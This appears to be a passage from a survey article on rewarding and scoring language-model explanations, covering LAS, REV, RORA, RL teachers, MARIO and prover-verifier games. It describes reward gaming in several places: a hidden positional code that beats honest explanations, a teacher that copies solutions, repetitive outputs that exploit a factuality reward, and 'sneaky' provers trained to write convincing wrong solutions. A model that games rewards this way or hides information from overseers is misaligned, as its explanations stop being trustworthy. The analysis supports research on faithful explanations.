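| Two models, one per answer | 88.53 | 10.32 | 99.84 | 6.74 |

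On SNLI, the reconstructor recovered 99.97% of decisions from the explanations of the single model that saw its own answer, but their LAS was only 4.34, about the same as for human explanations. The contrast is sharper on CommonsenseQA, where the same design beat human explanations on accuracy but had an LAS 16 points lower. A training reward based on accuracy alone would have ranked this design above every other source in the table, including people.

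Human explanations also leaked the answer, about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. A T5 model that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained separately recovered the answer from the human explanation alone at almost the same rates, 84.84% and 97.67%. Leakage is therefore normal, and Hase and colleagues write that they do not think it makes an explanation bad. They wanted to know whether an explanation also has content that helps a reader who has the input.

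To check the automatic score, three of the researchers did the reconstructor's task on 600 items. For each item, one person saw the input, another saw the explanation and the third saw both. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's, at 0.53, but the correlation for the gain on individual items was only 0.29.

T5 classed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but human readers recovered the decision from 87 of them. Another measure of disagreement came from the 159 explanations that changed T5's guess from wrong to right. The human score was zero for 104 of these, usually because a person could already predict the decision from the input. LAS is therefore reasonable for comparing systems over thousands of items but unreliable for judging a particular explanation, which matters if a training method rewards explanations one at a time.

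The comparisons between systems are not very stable either. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with different random seeds, the CommonsenseQA score of the single model that saw its answer went from −1.31 to 0.32 and then to 6.33. When they replaced T5 with RoBERTa, another language model, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09.

### Leakage and human ratings

Human ratings don't clearly avoid these problems. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations of 200 examples from each dataset on a five-point scale, and LAS did not predict the ratings well. In a regression of the ratings on the reconstructor's three kinds of success, leakage was the strongest predictor. When the reconstructor could recover the answer from the explanation alone, the rating was 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI.

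These effects are small, and the simple averages rank them differently. On CommonsenseQA, leaking explanations had an average rating of 2.58 and the others 2.44. The gap was larger between explanations with which the reconstructor succeeded when it also had the input (2.60) and those with which it failed (2.34). The regression also doesn't show that the leaked answer misled the raters. They were instructed to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer, and a thorough explanation will often let a reader recover the answer too. Still, a reward based on such ratings would not have discouraged leakage and might have encouraged it.

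### Training against leakage

Hase and colleagues then trained the explainer and the reconstructor together. The reconstructor learned to predict the explainer's decisions, and the explainer received the reward

a · p(y | x, e) − (1 − a) · p(y | e),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards explanations that work for a reader who has the input. The second is a penalty for explanations that work without it. The reward applied only to the explanation, so the explainer had no incentive to change its answers to more predictable ones. It also continued to train on correct answers and to imitate human explanations.

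Training on text is awkward because ordinary gradient methods need smooth steps, and choosing a word is all-or-nothing. Two solutions were tried. The first chose words normally but treated the choice as smooth when computing the gradient, and it used the logarithms of the two probabilities in the reward. The second was REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with the reward as written above. The table shows how LAS changed for the two designs in which one model both answers and explains.

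| Dataset and design | Before | Gradient training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, answer visible | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |
| CommonsenseQA, answer hidden | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| SNLI, answer visible | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| SNLI, answer hidden | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |

Gradient training reduced leakage, with the share of leaking explanations falling from 85.58% to 75.21% in the first row of the table. But only one of the four changes in LAS under gradient training was statistically significant, the rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI. Even that improvement is doubtful, because the same design scored −5.55 and −4.66 with two other random seeds and no reconstruction reward. Chance differences between seeds could therefore account for all of it.

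The reinforcement-learning runs were unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them. One possible cause is the balance of the training objective. Imitating human explanations had a weight of 0.15 under gradient training but 0.025 under reinforcement learning, where the reconstruction reward had a weight of 0.95. On SNLI, the BLEU score for the design with a visible answer fell from 19.41 to 9.83. The lower score means that the explanations had moved away from human wording, though they were not necessarily worse.

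A related worry, which Hase and colleagues call pragmatic drift, is that the private conventions of jointly trained models may make their explanations harder for people to understand. In the expert study, which did not include the jointly trained explainers, people were already better at predicting human answers from explanations, and T5 was better at predicting model answers. The difference averaged 12.83 percentage points. The researchers expected joint training to make this worse, but they did not repeat the human study afterwards, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

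### What the penalty pays for

The weak results might reflect small models and difficult optimization, but the reward itself also has problems. We can illustrate them with invented probabilities for the earlier example, in which a moderation model removes a post threatening a neighbour. In this illustration, the reconstructor assigns removal a probability of 0.85 given only the post, and 0.5 given no information. The table shows the reward for five possible explanations at *a* = 0.5 and at *a* = 0.8, the value Hase and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

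| Explanation | p(y \| x, e) | p(y \| e) | Reward, a = 0.5 | Reward, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Removed" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Threatens a named person" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.58 |
| Nothing at all | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.58 |
| "The last line is not a song lyric" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| A code readable only with the post | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, a bare restatement of the decision earns nothing, as the penalty's designers intended. The remark about the song lyric earns 0.20. It settles a real doubt for someone who has read the post but tells anyone else very little.

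But the honest explanation "threatens a named person" scores only 0.025, because the second model can reconstruct the decision from it alone. The explainer could score higher by writing nothing. The penalty applies both to explanations that give away the decision and to those that give such clear grounds that the decision is obvious.

The positional code from word selection scores best of all when it is moved into a written explanation. Suppose the explainer quotes a word from the first half of the post when it removes the post, and a word from the second half when it keeps the post. A reader who has only the quoted word can't tell which half it came from, so the penalty stays low, but a reader who also has the post can find the word and recover the decision every time. Because the two models train together, the reconstructor could learn this convention. Hase and colleagues do not report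 any such code, but they could not have detected one from their main score, LAS, because every wrong guess that the code corrected would have raised it.

The penalty therefore removes the most obvious way of giving the answer away, but a more obscure one, the code, still earns a higher reward than any honest explanation in the table. Lowering the penalty's weight doesn't solve this. At *a* = 0.8, the code still scores highest, and "Removed" beats "threatens a named person". If *a* rises above about 0.83, "Removed" also beats the remark about the song lyric. Hase and colleagues tried several values of *a* and kept the one with the best LAS, which was 0.8 or 0.9 in every setting. With so light a penalty, it is unsurprising that three quarters of the explanations in their best-documented case still leaked the answer.

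There is a general reason for the odd result that silence can beat honesty. Take the version with logarithms, set *a* to 0.5, and suppose that both predictions come from the best possible reader. Averaged over posts, the reward is

½ [H(Y | E) − H(Y | X, E)] = ½ I(Y; X | E).

I(Y; X | E) is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information the input adds about the decision once a reader has seen the explanation. An explanation that determines the decision by itself earns zero, because the input adds nothing. If the reader can work out every decision from the input alone, H(Y | X, E) is zero whatever the explanation contains, and the reward is highest when the explanation carries no information about the decision.

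In practice, training the explainers to imitate human explanations kept them from outputting nothing. Some later work replaces the leakage penalty with a KL penalty, which has a similar restraining effect.

### Leaking the answer and adding nothing

Leakage and emptiness are different faults, although they often occur together. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,221 human explanations from a later version of CoS-E by hand, according to whether each one leaked the answer and whether it supplied background knowledge. They then gave the questions and explanations to two T5 models, one trained without explanations and the other trained with explanations for 5% of its questions.

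| Kind of explanation | Share of dataset | Accuracy, no explanations in training | Accuracy, explanations for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, no knowledge | 44.80% | 46.80% | 89.03% |
| Leaks, with knowledge | 6.72% | 46.34% | 87.40% |
| No leak, with knowledge | 4.83% | 40.68% | 59.89% |
| No leak, no knowledge | 43.65% | 45.97% | 54.72% |

Adding knowledge helped by about 19 points when the explanation didn't contain the answer, though that row has only 59 questions. Leaking the answer helped by more than 40 points, and once an explanation leaked it, adding knowledge made no visible difference. This is an example of the one-bit argument in a real dataset, since a reader that already has the answer doesn't need the reasons.

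People's choices showed a difference that does not appear in the accuracy figures. Sun and colleagues wrote sentences that merely combined each question with its answer, then asked crowd workers which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background to understand the answer. On CoS-E, people rejected both the original explanation and the combined sentence in 92% of cases. On ECQA, which explains the same questions more carefully, they chose the original explanation over the combined sentence in 73%. ECQA explanations leaked the answer more often than those in CoS-E, so leakage was not the deciding factor. Sun and colleagues state that leakage does not make an explanation less useful to a person.

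### REV

If the real fault is emptiness, a score could measure what an explanation adds to an empty one. This is the idea behind REV, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each item, they generate a vacuous sentence *b* that combines the input with the answer, such as the earlier one about mushrooms and the refrigerator. One model predicts the answer from *b*, and another predicts it from *b* and the explanation together. The score is

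REV = log p(y | e, b) − log p(y | b).

If the answer has a probability of 0.80 given the vacuous sentence and 0.95 once the explanation is added, REV is log(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17. An explanation that only repeats *b* should score about zero. A negative score means the explanation makes the answer look less likely.

On ECQA, REV gave low scores to the vacuous sentences that had scored well on the two earlier measures, LAS and a related one from Wiegreffe and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge explanations from four sources for 230 questions: people, a model given the correct answer, a model that answered and then explained, and a model that explained and then answered. The workers and REV both ranked the sources in that order, but the other two measures swapped the last two.

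Scores for human explanations ranged from 1.39 on a set of questions about physical and other quantities to 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to e-SNLI explanations that follow the template "A implies B" and give no reasons. This is plausible, but the baseline may also be responsible. Their vacuous sentence for SNLI already states whether the first sentence implies the second, so even an excellent explanation can add almost nothing.

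*RORA* takes up this objection and adds the stranger one that an "explanation" that only repeated the question scored 0.436 under REV, higher than human explanations scored on any dataset in that paper. This is probably because the reader sees *b* but not the original question. It has to work out which part of the sentence about mushrooms is the answer, and repeating the question lets it do that.

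REV also does not measure factual accuracy and can reward support for a wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They gave a model increasingly distorted inputs, including a question about what happens after a day of housework. With little distortion, the model answered "get tired" and its explanation scored 1.36. With heavy distortion, it answered "backache", and its explanation, which defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33. Rewarding support for wrong answers is appropriate, since wrong decisions also have reasons, but REV does not test whether the model used the reasons it gives.

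### RORA

*RORA* leaves the input in place and tries to stop the reader from using the leaked part of the explanation. The method first trains a very simple model to predict the answer from explanations alone. Because such a model is too weak to follow an argument, the words that influence it most are probably shortcuts. A second model then rewrites those words as they might appear if the answer were "true", and again as if it were "false", while the correct label stays the same. The final reader trains on all the versions, with an extra penalty if its predictions rely on features that work in one version and not in another. The score is

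log p(y | x, e) − log p(y | x),

where the first probability comes from the reader trained to ignore leaks and the second from a reader without the explanation.

Deleting the suspicious words would be simpler, but the gaps can reveal what was deleted. In English, for example, a gap next to an auxiliary verb often marks a missing "not".

The test used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table compares explanations like this one with three versions that leak the answer. The rows use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

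| Score | Facts | Facts plus "The answer is True" | Question restated with its answer | Only "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

RORA is the only score here that ranks the facts above a bare statement of the answer, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes it. REV gives its highest score to the bare statement. LAS can't be computed for two of the columns because every explanation in them leaks the answer, leaving the non-leaking group empty. RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated better with human judgments, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV, though 0.36 still leaves most of the variation in the judgments unexplained.

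RORA relies on a simple model picking up shortcuts rather than reasons. This seems safe to assume for StrategyQA, where the answer follows from several facts together, but less safe for moderation, where the word "threatens" strongly predicts removal. The simple model would probably flag that word, and the final reader would learn to ignore it even though it gives the real reason for the decision. RORA could then undervalue honest explanations for much the same reason that Hase and colleagues' penalty does.

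The penalty would also miss the code that only a reader with the post can use. The simple model sees only the explanation, so it can't distinguish a word quoted from the first half of the post from any other word. The final reader also has the post, so it could learn the code, and the explanation would get credit for it. REV and RORA are evaluation scores, and neither paper trains an explainer to maximize them. Training one to do so would reward it for exploiting such gaps.

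### Explanations that make predictions worse

Some explanations reduce a reader's accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained T5 models to write explanations from the question and the answer options, without showing them the correct answer. A reader with explanations from the model trained on CoS-E chose the correct answer 43.9% of the time, and a reader with explanations from the model trained on ECQA did so 44.64% of the time. A reader with only the question reached 57.0%. The simulatability scores were therefore −13.1 and −12.36.

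Wiegreffe and colleagues had found the same pattern. On the later version of CoS-E, explanations written without access to an answer scored −12.77, explanations from a model that also produced an answer scored −6.06, and human explanations scored +19.09. Because human explanations usually point to the correct answer, a reader trained on them learns to rely on explanations, so it picks the wrong option when an explanation supports it.

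Both papers measured whether the reader found the *correct* answer, so the negative scores do not show that the explanations were unfaithful. If a model gets a question wrong, a faithful explanation should lead the reader to the same wrong answer. Hase and colleagues used the model's own decisions as the target and still found negative scores, the worst when the model could not see its answer while explaining. That is more troubling, because those explanations often argued for a different answer from the one the model had chosen.

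### Hidden labels and stronger readers

Recent work has replaced specially trained reconstructors with general language models, which may do the task themselves without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with four models of up to about 15 billion parameters. Each model received explanations of a classifier's behaviour, usually with some examples of its predictions, and then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations.

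The classifier had got half of the new texts wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would agree with it 50% of the time. With only the class names and no explanations or examples, the readers agreed with it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations usually raised agreement only a little. They helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers had more trouble solving the task themselves.

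Replacing class names such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class 0" and "Class 1" is meant to make the reader learn the classifier's behaviour from the examples and explanations instead of relying on prior knowledge about surgeons. But an explanation can still reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues added a trivial method that "explains" each prediction by naming the predicted class, revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". It beat every serious method of the same type, although its explanations contain no information about how the classifier works.

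Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully fix this, because a synonym or a description of surgery would still reveal the class. Poché and colleagues recommend including the trivial method in every such comparison, so that researchers can see how much of a score the label alone would earn. In their study, the models that read the explanations did not write out their reasoning before answering. Larger models might make more use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

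## Explanations of known answers, scored by a student model

Hase and colleagues rewarded explanations that let a reader recover the model's own decision, whether it was right or wrong. Other researchers have instead rewarded explanations that let a reader recover the correct answer. They usually have a different goal, which is to produce text that another model can learn from or reasoning that helps the model itself answer correctly.

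### A teacher that already has the solution

Many small reasoning models are trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning a small model (the student) on the written reasoning of a large one (the teacher). Developers first use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to solve problems. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, point out two drawbacks of this approach. A model rewarded only for correct answers learns little from problems it never solves, so the teacher has to be strong already. A model that is good at solving problems is also not necessarily good at explaining them.

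Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, an AI company in Japan, train a *reinforcement-learned teacher* as the explainer. Its prompt contains both a question and a written solution, so it only has to write a step-by-step explanation that connects them. A program then inserts the explanation between the question and the solution, where a student model's own reasoning would normally go, and gives all three to the student. The student is the reconstructor, and it does not change while the teacher trains.

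Let *q* be the question, *s* the solution and *t* the explanation. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and π_s stands for the probabilities that the student assigns to them. The first part of the reward is

r_SS = avg{log π_s(s | t, q)} + α · min{log π_s(s | t, q)},

where the average and the minimum run over the tokens of the solution. This is the basic reconstruction reward with a small extra weight on the solution's least expected token. It is high when the explanation makes the solution easy to predict, and few things do that better than a copy of the solution.

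The second part makes copying expensive:

r_KL = avg{KL(π_θ(t | s, q) ‖ π_s(t | q))} + α · max{KL(π_θ(t | s, q) ‖ π_s(t | q))}.

Here π_θ stands for the teacher's probabilities, and the average and maximum run over the tokens of the explanation. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one compares a teacher that has the solution with a student that has only the question and the explanation up to that point. It is large where the teacher writes something the student would not have expected. The full reward is r_SS − λ · r_KL, and Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

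### Three explanations of one answer

One problem in the paper asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when *x* is zero or more. The answer is [4, ∞), meaning every number from 4 upwards. A teacher could explain it in at least three ways:

- Bare answer: "The range is [4, ∞)."
- Unexplained leap: "The smallest value is 4 and there is no largest value, so the range is [4, ∞)."
- Derivation: "The function equals (x² + 2)². At x = 0 this is 2² = 4. As x grows, x² + 2 grows without limit, and so does its square. So the range is [4, ∞)."

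All three contain the answer, but they differ in how well they prepare the student for it. Suppose that the teacher, which has the solution, gives a probability of 0.99 to "4" as the next token. A student that has read only the question and "The range is [" might give it 0.20. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence at this point is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54.

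The number 4 first appears in the derivation after "At x = 0 this is 2² =". The student might now give it a probability of 0.95, which would lower the divergence to about 0.02.

The table uses invented but plausible averages for the whole explanations and leaves out the small α terms.

| Explanation | Log-probability of solution | Divergence | Full reward (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | −0.05 | 0.50 | −1.55 |
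| Unexplained leap | −0.10 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| Derivation | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.39 |

The first term alone ranks the bare answer highest, and the full reward reverses the order. Hase and colleagues' leakage penalty could not have reversed it, because the derivation also reveals the answer. The divergence penalty allows an explanation to reveal the answer completely, provided the student could have predicted each step.

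Under that condition, the most useful step in the derivation can also be the most heavily penalized, because a weak student might not think of rewriting the function as (x² + 2)². A clever idea and an unjustified jump receive the same penalty if the student finds them equally improbable. The penalty therefore favours explanations close to what the student could already have written.

The second term includes a maximum because a teacher could otherwise hide a leap in reasoning among thousands of predictable tokens, where averaging would dilute the penalty. In an explanation of 5,000 tokens, a single divergence of 1.54 adds only 0.0003 to the average. The α term adds another 0.015 regardless of length, which is about fifty times as much in this example.

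### What the students learned

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on just under 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They first used a short phase of ordinary fine-tuning to teach it the format, then ran 125 steps of reinforcement learning with 64 explanations per problem. The teacher then explained the same problems, and new students learned from its unedited explanations.

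The main comparison was with a dataset by the company Bespoke Labs that covers the same problems but uses reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Another language model had cleaned up that reasoning. The scores below are averages over a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a set of competition-style problems (MATH 500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Student | Before | After R1's reasoning | After the 7B teacher's explanations |
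|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 problems | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| 7B, 17,000 problems | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| 32B, 1,000 problems | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| 32B, 17,000 problems | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

Sakana AI's announcement gives 26.3% for the new method and 18.9% for R1 with the smaller student. These figures match the relative improvements over the student's original score, so they are not test scores.

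It is impressive that a 7B teacher can keep up with R1, but the margins are less secure than they look in the table. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each student got one attempt per problem. With the full dataset, the new students solved one more AIME problem than the R1 students at both sizes. That extra problem accounts for about 1.1 points of the overall gap, which is 2.9 points at 7B and 1.8 at 32B. With 1,000 problems the gaps are wider, but four AIME problems account for most of the gap at 32B.

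A separate experiment gives better evidence that the reward measures something useful. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of every problem. Cetin and colleagues ranked each problem's explanations by reward, then trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all the second-ranked ones, and so on. The students' scores followed the ranking, with a correlation above 0.89.

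The teacher's skill also carried over to a number puzzle it had not trained on, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from its explanations of the solutions did better than a model trained directly on the puzzle by reinforcement learning.

### Without the penalty, the teacher copies

Cetin and colleagues also trained a teacher with λ set to 0, so that the reward depended only on recovery of the solution. This teacher learned to repeat the solution. For a problem that asks how many sheets of paper are needed to print *N* pages double-sided, its explanation reproduced the entire supplied solution, including the headings, the line of code and the numbered commentary.

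| Teacher's reward | Average student score (7B) |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.50 |
| No minimum or maximum terms | 47.43 |
| No divergence penalty | 34.10 |
| (Student before training) | 39.17 |

Students of the copying teacher did worse than if they had learned nothing. This is unusually direct evidence for the argument about leakage. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the answer could be recovered from the explanation, training produced the explanation that leaks the most, and an independent test showed that students learned nothing useful from it.

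The usual KL penalty did not prevent the teacher from drifting towards copying. According to the paper, this run kept every other setting, including a penalty (β = 0.04) for moving away from a reference copy of the teacher. One likely reason the penalty failed is that the training procedure updated the reference copy towards the current teacher every 32 steps, so as the teacher drifted towards copying, the reference did too.

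Removing the minimum and maximum terms did less damage. The explanations became almost twice as long as R1's and repeatedly restated the same steps, the dilution that the maximum term was meant to prevent.

These scores all measure teaching value rather than faithfulness. The prompt supplied the solution, so the teacher made no decision that its explanation could be faithful to. The explanations imitate a search that never took place. The paper's sample explanation of the range problem opens with "Okay, so I need to find the range", although the range is already in the prompt. If the supplied solution were wrong, the same reward would favour an explanation that made it look natural.

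### MARIO

An earlier method scored explanations against the correct answer without showing that answer to the explainer. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model to write an explanation and then an answer. Their method, MARIO, first trains the model to imitate explanations from the much larger GPT-3. It then sorts the model's own explanations by quality and trains it to associate each quality level with a marker. At test time, the marker for the highest level prompts the model to write its best explanations.

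Quality has four components. An explanation should make sense on its own, avoid repetition, lead to a correct answer, and be "consistent". Consistency is the reconstruction reward:

P(O | Q, R) − P(O | Q),

where *Q* is the question, *R* the explanation and *O* the correct answer. Two separate reader models supply the probabilities, one trained with explanations and one without.

One question describes a bread knife that cuts bread smoothly and cake roughly, and asks which has less resistance. The correct answer is bread. If the model is inclined to answer cake, an explanation that reveals why will push the student model towards cake and lower the score, while a good argument for bread will raise it. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the model's actual prediction, and they argue that misleading explanations help nobody.

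By the paper's own standard, the method worked. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 57.64% to 65.07%, and people preferred MARIO's explanations to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model on 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. The raters saw the correct answer, so they too were judging how well the explanations supported it. Reconstruction may have contributed little to these gains, because consistency, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, rose only from −0.02 to 0.04 on StrategyQA and stayed at 0.19 on QASC, a science dataset.

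The consistency score doesn't penalize an explanation for stating the answer. One of the GPT-3 explanations that the model was trained to imitate begins "Bees are necessary to spread flower seeds", which is the question with the correct option filled in. The only restraint is that the model isn't given the correct option, so any answer it states is a guess.

Ramnath and colleagues did find their model exploiting another reward, which was based on whether a language model judged an explanation factually correct. Asked whether snow leopards can swim, their model wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a reward for varied wording stopped the repetition, but the explanations then became incomplete.

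In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue that the consistency reward favors persuasive justification, because an outside judge checks whether the explanation supports the correct answer. They say this may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. Suppose the model answers "bread" because the user hinted at it. "You suggested bread" would be a faithful explanation, but if hints are often wrong, a remark about how easily the knife goes through bread would help the reader more. The objection is sound in principle, but Cheah and colleagues do not report testing whether MARIO suppresses such disclosures. Their own method rewards a model for mentioning an inserted phrase only if the phrase changed its decision.

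### Reasoning scored by the likelihood of a reference answer

Since 2025, several groups have applied the same idea to a model's chain of thought, using one model as both explainer and reconstructor. The usual way to train reasoning is to check the final answer with a program, which works for a number but not for a proof or a paragraph about law. These methods instead append the correct answer from the dataset (the reference answer) to the model's reasoning and base the reward on the probability that the model assigns to that answer.

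Let *x* be the question, *z* the reasoning and a* the reference answer. The main versions differ mostly in how they turn the probability into a reward:

- VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses the probability itself, π(a* | x, z).
- RLPR, from Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, subtracts the same average without any reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.
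- JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses log π(a* | x, z), or in its stronger version the logarithm of the average probability over several pieces of reasoning.
- *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability. It keeps the text before the model's boxed final answer and replaces the answer in the box with the correct one.

None of them has a penalty term for reasoning that merely states the answer. Instead, the model writes the reasoning before the reference answer appears, so it can't copy that answer. The model can still guess, but it is rewarded only if the guess is right.

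How well this works depends on the formula. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without any reasoning. If its reasoning settles on an answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the correct one gets 0.001. The table shows the average reward for a short answer that counts as one token. The last column applies to *GeneralThinker* and the simpler version of JEPO.

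| Reasoning | VeriFree | RLPR | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Bare guess, right 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.16 | −5.53 |
| Derivation, right 70% of the time | 0.69 | 0.55 | −2.08 |
| Derivation, right 90% of the time | 0.89 | 0.71 | −0.70 |

All three rewards rank more accurate derivations higher, so they encourage reasoning whenever it improves accuracy. A bare guess does no better than silence under VeriFree, but it does better under RLPR, where the reward can't fall below 0 and a wrong guess therefore isn't penalized. The logarithm penalizes guessing severely, but it also penalizes imperfect reasoning. A derivation that is right 70% of the time scores below silence, even though it more than triples the model's accuracy.

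These are averages, and on any single question a lucky guess earns as much reward as a complete derivation of the same answer. If the model can already answer a question without reasoning, no version gives it much incentive to write any reasoning.

The reported gains are in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VeriFree scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 59.8% before training and 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers. RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven tests, compared with 52.6% for the same base model trained with rule-based checking. These results show that the reasoning helped the model reach correct answers, but not whether the reasoning was faithful, since a useful but incomplete account could also improve accuracy.

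*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by measuring how much the reasoning affects the final answer and whether a separate verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from it. As the title states, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee either property. This applies to VeriFree too, because Zhou and colleagues prove that its reward is equivalent on average to rewarding correct answers when only one wording of the answer counts as correct.

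Zhou and colleagues also worry that JEPO could teach a model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. Besides rewarding the reasoning, JEPO trains the model to produce the reference answer after whatever reasoning it has written. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, this step still teaches the model to write 6. VeriFree has a similar step but weights it by the probability of the correct answer given the reasoning, which would be very low here. Zhou and colleagues present their concern about JEPO as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

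Tang and colleagues also describe a fuller version of their objective, in which a second model writes the reasoning after seeing the answer. Calling that model *q*, the objective is the average, over reasoning that *q* writes, of

log π(a* | x, z) − log [q(z | x, a*) / π(z | x)].

The first part rewards recovering the answer. The second averages to the KL divergence between a writer that has seen the answer and one that has not. Apart from the weights and the averaging over tokens, this is the reward that Cetin and colleagues gave their teacher. Mathematically, the ideal writer produces the reasoning that the model without the answer would write when it gets the answer right. Tang and colleagues did not train such a writer because a second large model takes a lot of computing resources.

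### When the reasoning disappears

These rewards differ more on long answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole proof is about 7 in 10 billion. VeriFree's reward would then be almost zero, while RLPR's average would still be 0.9. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained VeriFree only on answers shorter than seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues replaced RLPR's average with the likelihood of the whole answer, their score on a set of theorem-based questions fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

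Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these options on mathematics problems with short answers and on tasks with long ones. Only the log-probability worked in every setting, but it also made the chain of thought shorter at the start of training in all of them. Its length later recovered on the short-answer problems but stayed very short on the long-answer tasks, where the model did about as well as one that had learned to write the answers without reasoning.

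One possible cause, as the table above suggests, is that the logarithm can make unreliable reasoning score worse than none. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried adding a reward for length and a KL penalty. Both preserved the reasoning but hurt performance. Tang and colleagues had earlier reported that JEPO predicted long proofs better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The two groups used different models and somewhat different objectives, so their results don't strictly conflict. But in the newer experiments, rewarding the model for recovering a long answer left almost no explanation to evaluate.

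### Judging a solution instead of recovering it

A second model can also read a complete solution, including its answer, and judge whether it is correct. Stating an answer then gives no advantage by itself, because every solution states one. But the model writing the solutions may learn to write wrong ones that look right.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small verifier to predict whether solutions are correct, including solutions written to mislead it. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepts. The process repeats, so the verifier learns from the incorrect solutions that fooled it.

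On the range problem, a sneaky prover might rewrite the function as (x² + 2)², point out that a square is never negative, and conclude that the range is [0, ∞). Every step before the conclusion is true. A student asked to recover the answer would confidently produce [0, ∞), so a reward based on recovering that answer would be high. To catch the error, a verifier has to notice that x² + 2 is never less than 2.

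Over the course of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues aimed for legibility, meaning reasoning that is clear and easy to check, but a legible solution may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer.

The effect extended to people who had limited time to check the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the training also produced a model whose wrong solutions people were less likely to catch.

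## Whether explanations help predict a model's answers to related questions

Some researchers tell the observer the model's decision and ask the observer to predict what the model would decide about a related input, so that an explanation can't help just by leaking the original decision.

Suppose an observer knows that the moderation model removed the post threatening a neighbour, and has to predict its decision on the same post with the neighbour's name taken out. The explanations "removed" and "breaks the rules" don't help. The explanation "threatens a named person" suggests that the altered post would stay up. If the model removes that post too, the explanation has misled the observer.

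Let X and Y be the original input and decision, and let X′ and Y′ be the related input and the model's decision on it. The most that an explanation E can tell the observer is

I(Y′; E | X, Y, X′),

the information it carries about the new decision for someone who already has the other three. This is zero if the explanation depends only on the original decision, whether it restates that decision or signals it with a punctuation mark.

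Most of the evidence comes from ordinary language models, which had no training to make their explanations predictive in this way.

### Cues that explanations leave out

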